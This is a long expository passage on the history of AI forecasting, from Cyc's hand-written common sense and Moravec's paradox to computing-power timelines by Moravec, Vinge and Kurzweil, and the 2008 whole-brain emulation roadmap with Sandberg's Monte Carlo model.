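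Lenat forecast that about a million hand-written statements would "prime the pump", and that from the mid-1990s Cyc would acquire most of its knowledge by reading and machine learning. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that the million were in place after a person-century of work. They included "You have to be awake to eat" and the observation that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Many statements were true only in some contexts, so Cyc stored its statements with the contexts in which they held. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Lenat wrote that he had begun with little chance of success, but that his hopes for the next ten years were now very high.

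The takeoff didn't happen. Liu, in *Cyc*, counts 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over forty years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc's builders produced about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995, and a rough calculation from Liu's totals gives about 15,000 for the whole project. If the system had begun to learn mainly by reading, the rate should have risen far more. The comparison is only suggestive, because Lenat warned that the number of statements is a poor measure of knowledge.

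Cyc did find some users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described work with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that would find patients for clinical studies and explain why it chose them. But even there, the developers first had to add new medical knowledge.

### Common sense from text

Lenat had a good argument for writing the knowledge by hand. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Like Bar-Hillel with his toy box, Lenat thought that a program needs knowledge of the world to work out which meaning is right, and he claimed that statistics about which words occur together cannot replace it. He also pointed out that nobody publishes facts as obvious as the ones in Cyc.

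Language models later acquired much of this knowledge from text, which few people in the 1980s expected. Writers seldom state that people must be awake to eat, but they often describe people waking up and then having breakfast. A large network trained to predict the next word can learn the regularity from such descriptions. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentence pairs like Lenat's. By 2019 language models trained further on such problems were scoring above 90%, as Kocijan and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Lenat was right that simple word counts would fail, but he mistakenly assumed that no statistical method could do much better.

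A model can pass a test of pronouns and still make an elementary mistake about an unfamiliar physical situation, so it is unclear how much common sense the test measures. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Kocijan's co-authors, maintained in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". But he was describing the systems of 2023, and his complaint is about reliability and reasoning. Lenat set out to remove a different obstacle, that machines could get everyday knowledge only if people typed it in, and this is no longer true.

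### Moravec's paradox

Text contains much less of the skill needed to pick up a cup. As American Heritage remarks of Cyc, people don't store their knowledge of how to walk in declarative sentences. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Shannon had made a similar distinction in 1961 between long calculations and pattern recognition.

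Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them elaborate machinery for doing both without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, so people are bad at it and notice the effort. On this view, tasks that feel effortless may need far more computation than tasks that feel hard.

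If evolutionary age alone determined difficulty, machines should master recent human abilities first and ancient ones last. Chess and R1 fit this pattern, as does the Pentagon's "smart truck", a battlefield vehicle meant to drive itself, which the Pentagon dropped in 1989. But neural networks matched a human benchmark at labelling photographs in 2015, years before any program could write a fluent page, even though recognising objects by sight is far older than language. Everyday reasoning wasn't cheap to automate either, as Cyc's cost shows. The time evolution took is also a doubtful measure of difficulty, since animals had been flying for hundreds of millions of years when engineers managed it within a few decades.

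A better predictor seems to be whether a task has clear rules or many recorded examples. Chess has clear rules, and photographs and text provide many examples. Robot tasks have neither clear rules nor a comparable record of what hands feel and do. Moravec's account still explains why programmers couldn't write the rules for walking, which people know unconsciously, but it explains much less about what a machine can learn from data.

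### Robots in unfamiliar places

McCarthy guessed in 1978 that domestic robots were five to 500 years away. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked a forecast that robots would take 95% of American grounds and maintenance jobs within 10 to 20 years. He found no robots doing those jobs at the time and no realistic demonstrations of robots that might do them (Brooks, 2017).

In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The company trained it on about 400 hours of housework recorded in roughly 100 homes, plus data from other robots and the web. The robot tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, working for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. In November 2025 the company reported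 that a successor, which also learned from practice and correction, had made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The extra training roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The company ran all these tests itself, on tasks it chose.

Results were worse in an open competition, the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set 50 long household tasks in virtual homes. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Factory results look much better because the surroundings hardly change. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, said in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant. Those robots did one job at a prepared station, much as R1 configured one family of computers.

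Housework is harder partly because errors accumulate. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish a twenty-step job only 36% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it needs to get about 99.5% of its steps right, or to notice its mistakes and correct them.

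## Dates calculated from computing power, 1988–2005

Hans Moravec thought robots saw and moved so badly because their computers were far too weak. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls coming to this view in the early 1970s, when his laboratory's mainframe couldn't keep up with even basic stereo vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

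Nobody can schedule a breakthrough, but the price of computing had been falling steadily for decades. If Moravec was right, a forecaster could calculate a date:

*year* = *present year* + *T* × log₂(*B* / *C*)

Here *B* is the number of operations per second that would match a brain, *C* is the number a fixed sum of money buys today, and *T* is the time *C* takes to double. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed for *C* to reach *B*.

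### Moravec's retina

The hard part is *B*. Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked it out like this:

1. The retina reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
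2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

In 1998, AI researchers typically had about 500 MIPS of computing power each. Matching the brain would take 200,000 times as much, or 17.6 doublings. If power doubled every year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, their computers would reach that level around 2016. Doubling every 18 months gives 2024, and doubling every two years gives 2033. Moravec expected cheap machines to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s.

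He had made the same kind of calculation twice before:

| Year | Operations per second | Basis | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain | In about ten years, with spending on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | In a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, in a $1,000 computer by 2030 |
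| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume | In a $1,000 computer in the 2020s |

Moravec switched from neuron count to volume because most neurons in the brain are much larger than those in the retina. This raised his estimate of the computing power needed tenfold, but the date for a cheap machine hardly changed, because the price of computing had been falling faster than he had assumed in 1988.

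Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Ordinary chess programs ran about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

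The hardware forecasts have been fairly accurate. Moravec reports that by 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that ran over 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $6 million. That met his 1988 target for a supercomputer about six years early. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in January 2025, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second at standard 32-bit precision and roughly four times as many at 16-bit, which neural networks can use. An arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as an instruction, but the card is still close to his 1998 target.

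Moravec was much less consistent about when machines would think. In a 1998 exchange he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020". But in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots with 100 trillion instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after such computers would have become cheap. The formula doesn't explain this gap because it leaves out software.

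### Vinge's range

Vinge, who relied on the same hardware trend, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising it within thirty years. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still a few years away.

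Vinge also described a 1992 workshop at which specialists debated how close computers were to matching the brain's computing power. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers could be short of the brain by a factor of 10¹⁰.

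If hardware performance doubles every 18 months, underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of 10¹⁰ delays the forecast date by only about 50 years. But Vinge thought that in this case the singularity might never happen, because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. His point applies to every date in this section, since an exponential trend makes up for an underestimate of the brain only if the trend continues.

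### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition, believed the trend would speed up. He set out his dates in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and gave the mathematics in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In it, he reported that the computer speed a dollar could buy had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and was doubling every year by about 2000.

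Kurzweil's model has two main quantities: *V*, the computing power that a dollar buys, and *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. More knowledge leads to better computers, which speed up the growth of knowledge, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises too, which he calls double exponential growth.

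The model's weak point is its assumption that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. This assumption resembles the proportionality thesis that Chalmers found in the argument for an intelligence explosion, and diminishing returns would undermine both.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. In his 1999 book, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2019. His 2001 essay gives about 2020 in one place and 2023 in another. The 2023 date assumes that neural-network calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, an advantage he estimated was worth about six years.

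Kurzweil's fitted curve gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2025. That year's $999 graphics card is about 900 times slower than that at 32-bit precision and 200 times slower at 16-bit, mainly because progress slowed. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), found that the speed a dollar buys in graphics processors doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, whereas Kurzweil's curve has it doubling about every year.

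The date of 2045 for the singularity comes from a further calculation in the 2005 book, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new computers will add at least 10²⁶ calculations a second.
3. This equals the capacity of all living human brains, at 10¹⁶ each for 10 billion people.
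4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶, so each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil puts the singularity at step 4. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason for choosing a factor of a billion. If computing capacity is what transforms the world, matching the capacity of all humanity in the early 2030s should already be profoundly disruptive. The billionfold figure makes more sense as a way to set an upper limit on the date than as the basis for a best guess.

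Kurzweil's other well-known prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he made a bet on it. He expected the hardware to be ready earlier and the software to come from studying the brain.

### How much the brain estimate matters

At a panel discussion published as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that this would barely matter. The table compares his answer with the delay at constant doubling times:

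| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Kurzweil's delay | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| 1 million | 17 years | 30 years | 50 years |
| 1 billion | 26 years | 45 years | 75 years |

Kurzweil was right that the predicted date is surprisingly insensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power, but it is sensitive to the doubling time. A 1,000-fold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by about ten doublings, or about 25 years at the pace Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured.

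Errors of that size are quite possible. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave widely different estimates himself. He doubted that the retina, a flat and highly optimised structure, was a good guide to the dense three-dimensional cortex. His neuron counts make the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina, which implies 10¹² to 10¹³ instructions a second. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's estimate too small, but on these numbers it was too large. When he instead counted signals between small columns of cortex, he got 10¹⁶. Moravec defended volume as the better measure, because evolution can build two small neurons with the resources needed for one large one.

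In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is under 10%. One of his methods, which adds up the work done by synapses and neurons, gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which includes both Moravec's 1998 figure and Kurzweil's. Computing power would take 20 years to grow from the bottom of that range to the top if it doubled every 18 months, and 33 years if it doubled every two and a half years. These figures are for matching the brain's performance, and a detailed emulation could need far more.

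In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used such estimates to work out how much computation it would take to train an AI system with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked only what it would take to run one. One of her lower estimates, 10²⁴ operations, is the total for a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years, or a billion seconds. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, covered all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, based on how much data a neural network of roughly brain size would need, and reached a median date of about 2050.

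Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train its language model PaLM in 2022, and the model was far from able to do everything an adult can. So a human lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time. Cotra still moved her median date earlier that year, to about 2040, partly because she now thought automating AI research would be enough to transform the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. An AI system will use different algorithms from the brain, so he saw no reason for the two to need similar amounts of computation. This is a strong objection to a precise date but a weaker one to using the brain as a rough guide, since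 the brain shows that some algorithm can produce human intelligence with that much computation.

### Hardware, software and brain scans

Moravec had historical evidence that the speed of AI progress depended on computing power. The computing power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew. After 1990 it doubled every year, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country.

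The economist Robin Hanson replied that these successes were a biased sample. He wrote that many AI researchers had avoided vision and speech because those fields needed fast computers, and had chosen problems where they thought knowledge was lacking instead. Faster computers would not obviously help with those problems. Another commentator, Wlodzislaw Duch, gave the example of Japan's Fifth Generation project.

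Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody suddenly gave a few researchers enormous computers. He also agreed that intuition requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed. But he didn't think researchers could get that knowledge by skimming off "the conscious surface of human thought", as he believed McCarthy, Newell and Simon had tried to.

Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". His main plan for getting the software was to scan the brain, work out the algorithms of each region and copy them. But a fast computer doesn't provide the scan, and the price of processors is a poor guide to how long one will take. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil argued understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, but never compared its pace with hardware's. Without that comparison, he had no basis for expecting the two to be ready at the same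 time.

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, later gave Moravec's side of the argument much better support than he had in 1998. The network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 was similar in design to networks from the late 1980s, but its makers had far more labelled photographs and trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards. They did not need to understand the visual cortex first. Hanson's knowledge-limited problems also turned out to depend on computing power, once programs could acquire the knowledge from text. Kurzweil had expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, which was only slightly early.

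Moravec described the arrangement that AI companies now use. Large computers "at the factory" would learn from huge sets of examples, and the makers would copy the results into many cheaper machines. But he didn't take this into account when he calculated his dates. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when people were so plentiful, so AI would have to wait for $1,000 machines. A company that can sell a trained program to millions of customers has good reason to spend much more than $20 million, and companies eventually did.

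### The audits of Kurzweil

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, so people have been able to grade them. Kurzweil graded the first list himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Of 147 predictions, he counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He combined the first two groups to claim a success rate of 86%.

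Stuart Armstrong, lead author of the study of famous AI predictions discussed earlier, asked volunteers to do the grading instead. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and his nine volunteers judged about half of them right and half wrong. Armstrong considered this pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, who judged most of the statements false.

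Much of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' half comes from how generously the graders interpreted the predictions. For example, Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer would reach 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2009. The journalist Daniel Lyons listed this among his failures in *Newsweek*, and Kurzweil answered that Google's computers, taken together, amounted to such a machine. No single supercomputer passed that speed on the standard benchmark until China's Tianhe-2 in 2013. The volunteers had no reputation at stake, so their grades are probably more reliable. But such scores count a prediction about portable computers as heavily as one about the brain, and are of little use for judging the forecasts on which the singularity depends.

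### The scanning forecasts

Kurzweil based his case for brain scanning on an analogy with the human genome project. Critics had calculated that the project would take thousands of years at the speed of the first machines, but the machines improved and it finished slightly early. In 2001 Kurzweil thought that scanning a frozen brain slice by slice was already feasible and needed only more speed.

He preferred to scan the brain from inside, using billions of "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells or smaller. They would travel through the capillaries, record every relevant feature from close up and send the data out by radio. He called 2030 a conservative date for this. He wrote that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a device one millimetre across in 2001 would be as small as a red blood cell by about 2030, but shrinking it doesn't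 give it power, steering or a way to transmit through tissue.

The deadlines for some of these forecasts have arrived. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* includes a timeline in which computers can simulate the entire human brain by 2025. Large computers can run as many simplified neurons as a brain has, but none reproduces the workings of a whole human brain, and nobody has the scan needed to do so. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected people to be able to map every neuron, connection and synapse in a human brain "by the third decade" of the century. If that means by the start of the decade, the deadline has passed. If it means by the end of 2030, much of the work remains, because the largest synapse-level map of human brain tissue so far covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain.

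Scanning from outside the skull has also fallen far behind his trend. In the 2005 book he claimed that the combined spatial and temporal resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. By 2026, 21 doublings would have improved it about two million times. If all of that improvement went into spatial resolution, a scanner that distinguished one-millimetre cubes in 2005 would now distinguish cubes eight micrometres across, smaller than many nerve cells. In 2024, French researchers using one of the most powerful human MRI scanners reported details of 0.2 millimetres in slices one millimetre thick.

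Kurzweil told WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* that reverse engineering of the human brain would be finished by 2029. A little over three years remain before 2030, and no laboratory has shown a nanobot that can scan a brain from its capillaries, in people or in animals. According to Boing Boing (2011), he expected scanning and uploading of individual minds to be routine by the late 2030s. In a later interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he still expected nanobots to enter the brain through the capillaries and had not changed his 2045 date.

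## The roadmap for whole-brain emulation, 2008–2014

Kurzweil predicted when brain scanning would arrive by extending trends, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom listed the requirements for an emulation and tried to estimate how far away each one was. Their 2008 report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, microscopy, computing and nanotechnology discussed the obstacles. Sandberg and Bostrom followed a rule proposed by the computer scientist Nick Szabo, that anyone who designs a technology nobody can yet build should list the design's untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them.

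### Scanning, translating and running

The roadmap splits the project into three jobs: scanning a preserved brain, translating the images into a model, and running the model together with a simulated body and surroundings. To translate the images, software has to trace the neurons, find their synapses, and estimate the model's unknown parameters.

Recording from a living brain isn't one of the three, though Zanichelli and colleagues later included it in theirs. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that software could work out what a synapse does from how it looks in a scan. They called this the hardest and least understood part of the translation. They already knew that some synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor, and that these look the same as working ones under an electron microscope. A scan might therefore have to detect particular proteins as well as shapes.

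The roadmap named computing power and the money for large scanning facilities as the factors most likely to delay a successful project. This makes sense only if somebody solves the problem of translating brain scans into working models along the way. The roadmap also pointed out that money can quickly buy more computers or microscopes but does much less to speed up the understanding of neurons.

### Levels of detail

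How much computing an emulation needs depends on how finely it models the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a list of eleven levels from John Fiala, a workshop participant. Level 1 models the brain as a set of information-processing modules, level 2 models it as a network of regions, and level 11 models it down to quantum interactions within molecules. The table gives their estimates for running one human brain at normal speed at the main levels in between. The years in the table assume a hardware budget of $1 million.

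| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Year for memory | Operations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | By 2008 | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
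| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 1 million | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10 million | 2034 | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

A budget of $1 billion would make the memory affordable 14.4 years earlier. It would make the processing power affordable 19.1 years earlier on the trend for ordinary computers and 11.1 years earlier on the trend for supercomputers.

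The figures for level 5 show how the estimates work. The model divides each of 10¹¹ neurons into about 10,000 compartments, short segments with nearly the same voltage throughout, for 10¹⁵ in all. Each compartment has ten changing quantities, stored in one byte apiece, so the model needs 10¹⁶ bytes, or 10,000 terabytes. If updating a compartment takes 1,000 operations and the computer updates every compartment 10,000 times a second, it must perform 10²² operations a second.

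For level 4, the same multiplication, with 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 updates a second, gives 10¹⁹, ten times the number in the table. The error matters little here, since a factor of ten shifts the date by only about four to six years.

A bigger problem is that the supercomputer dates, which are for a $1 million machine, start from Roadrunner, a Los Alamos computer that passed 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008. An appendix to the same report puts Roadrunner's price at about $100 million. The appendix's formula for supercomputer prices moves the dates seven or eight years later, to about 2026 for a spiking network and about 2041 for electrophysiology.

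The slower trend has turned out to be more accurate. It implied that $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2023. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the American supercomputer El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸, and such machines typically cost about $600 million. The supercomputer formula predicts that $600 million would buy about 75 times El Capitan's speed in 2024. AI clusters come closer to that prediction. xAI's Colossus, for example, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ operations a second, but only at 16-bit precision.

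More computing power can partly make up for a lack of understanding. Modeling a whole brain region as one unit requires knowing what the region does, which may be extremely complicated. Molecular models follow simpler, better-known rules but have vastly more parts. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough, and that emulation of simple mammals would be possible one or two decades sooner.

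### Which level is enough

Nobody at the workshop knew whether level 5 was enough. In an informal poll, most participants put the necessary level somewhere from 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought an emulation might need the states or locations of protein complexes (levels 8 and 9), at least at first. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4. On the trend for ordinary computers, there would be enough for level 4 in 2042 and for level 6 in 2087.

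The plan works only if there is a level below which a model can safely leave out the details. Physicists call this scale separation. In a laser, a few equations for the overall pattern of light predict its behaviour well without following each atom. In turbulent water, small eddies keep changing the large ones, so a model can't leave them out. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain is more like the laser, and suggested that the right level might be the synapse.

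They proposed to find this level by experiment. Researchers would model the same small piece of nervous tissue at several levels of detail and compare each model with the tissue. They could also start with the most detailed model possible and simplify it until its behaviour changed noticeably. The retina seemed a good place to start because it is accessible, fairly well understood and not too complicated. A more demanding test was to train a small animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation responded as the animal had learned to.

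Such experiments can rule out a level of detail more easily than they can show that it is sufficient. A spiking model might reproduce the retina perfectly and still fail in a part of the brain that stores memories, where slow chemical changes in the synapses may matter more. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the model may lack a necessary detail or may just have the wrong parameter values.

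Sandberg and Bostrom judged how likely an emulation was to need various extra details and how much trouble each would cause. They thought it very likely to need short-term changes in synapses and some undiscovered chemical messengers, but expected these to cause only minor problems. They thought it might also need glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Modelling glia as finely as neurons would require at least ten times as much memory, but the increase in processing would be much smaller, because glia typically act over seconds and neurons over milliseconds. Quantum computation in the brain would rule out every scanning method then conceived, but they considered it very unlikely.

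The first emulation might also need more detail than later ones, because its builders wouldn't yet know what they could safely leave out. So a forecast based on the level of detail that eventually proves sufficient may predict the first success too early.

### Sandberg's random runs

The dates in the roadmap say only when the hardware might be ready. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when everything would be ready. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a result, and repeats this many times to see how the results are spread. Each run of his model goes like this:

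1. Pick the level of detail an emulation needs. The average is at detailed electrophysiology, with a typical spread of one level either way. This gives the computing power required.
2. Pick a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Pick a curve for how much computing a dollar will buy. The computer fits an S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens out, to a random sample of historical data. The hardware is ready in the year when the budget first buys enough.
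4. Pick a year within the next 30 in which serious work on scanning begins, then a time for it to succeed, averaging about ten years.
5. Pick a time, from the same starting year, for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Take the latest of the three dates.

In one run, work might begin in 2027, with scanning succeeding in 2039, neuroscience in 2052 and hardware in 2061. The emulation would then arrive in 2061 because of the hardware, and better microscopes would not have made it earlier. If a coarser model had been enough and the hardware had been ready by 2035, the emulation would have arrived in 2052, because neuroscience would have been the last to succeed.

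Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Assuming emulation eventually arrives, half of the simulated dates fall before 2064, a quarter before 2053, and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% fall before 2040.

The condition "if it ever arrives" implies that the even odds of an emulation by 2064 apply only to the 80% of runs in which emulation eventually happens. In the other 20%, computing power levels off before it is sufficient. The chance of an emulation by 2064 across all runs would then be about 40%.

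Hardware arrived last in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The early dates tend to come from runs in which scanning or neuroscience arrived last, partly because work on both begins within 30 years in the model. The late dates come mainly from runs in which hardware arrived last, including some in which growth in computing power flattened and only just reached the required level.

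The cause of the delay also affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will be able to emulate mice and then larger animals well before they can afford to emulate a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, the field might seem to make no progress for decades and then succeed suddenly, when computers are already far more powerful than emulation requires. In some of these runs, $1 million would pay for billions of emulations from the start. Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take these extreme cases.

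The median also depends heavily on how he extended the hardware trend. With an older set of data it moves to 2059, and 51% of runs never succeed. With a plain exponential curve it moves to 2115. The exponential has no ceiling but gives a later date because it follows the slower average growth of the whole period, while the S-shaped curves pick up the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg wrote that alternative data and curves don't change his conclusions drastically. That is fair for his conclusion that emulation could go from very unlikely to likely within a few decades, but not for the median, which the exponential curve moves by half a century.

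### What the model leaves out

Sandberg warned that his inputs were largely his own guesses, so the model mainly shows what those guesses imply when combined. He also left out the possibility that emulation can't work at all, because he saw no way to put a probability on it. For instance, scans might be unable to show the relevant details.

Other omissions could move the date either way. The model has no budget for scanning and leaves out any effect of better scans on neuroscience, though Sandberg thought they would probably speed it up. It treats electricity as free, even though in some runs a single emulation would use more of it than the whole world produced. It also makes no explicit allowance for help from AI, which Sandberg and Bostrom had said could greatly accelerate neuroscience.

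The assumption that serious work would begin within 30 years is uncertain too. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation.

Finally, Sandberg ignored computer memory because he expected it to be sufficient many years before processing power was. For the simpler models that people can now consider running, processing power has turned out to be sufficient first.

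### Memory before arithmetic

Processors have improved much faster than the parts that supply them with data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of exchanging data between chips 1.4-fold. At these rates, over twenty years, processing speed grows about 59,000-fold, memory speed 110-fold and the speed of the links between chips 29-fold.

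In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom found that the amount of memory a dollar bought grew tenfold in 4.8 years, while memory access speed took about 19 years to improve by the same factor. They suggested that an emulation might need many processors, each with its own memory, but they did not account for access speed when predicting when emulation would be possible.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the requirements of two kinds of model. The simpler model uses point neurons, which have no shape. Each neuron adds up its inputs as a voltage that slowly leaks away, then fires and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. The more detailed model divides each neuron into five compartments, models the ion channels in each, and lets synapses temporarily strengthen or weaken with use.

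For a mouse, they estimated that simulating each neuron requires 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The mouse's 70 million neurons therefore need 1 to 2 terabytes. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, a recent graphics processor, is fast enough for the arithmetic but has only 0.288 terabytes of memory, so four to eight are needed to hold the model.

The next table applies the same figures to a human brain, on the assumption that a human neuron needs the same resources as a mouse neuron. The lower figures are for point neurons and the higher ones are for neurons with five compartments. For arithmetic, each processor is assumed to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of the older chips in Colossus.

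| | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for 86 billion neurons | 1,300 terabytes | 2,600 terabytes |
| Processors needed to hold the model | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Operations per second | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Processors needed for the arithmetic | 26 | 340 |

Memory is therefore the limiting requirement in both cases, by a factor of more than 170 for the simple model and about 26 for the detailed one. The true numbers could well be larger. The 2008 roadmap allowed 8,000 terabytes for a spiking network, because it assumed 10,000 connections per neuron and 8 bytes per connection. Storing that much would take about 28,000 of these processors. Researchers have already used 14,000 of them for one human-scale model.

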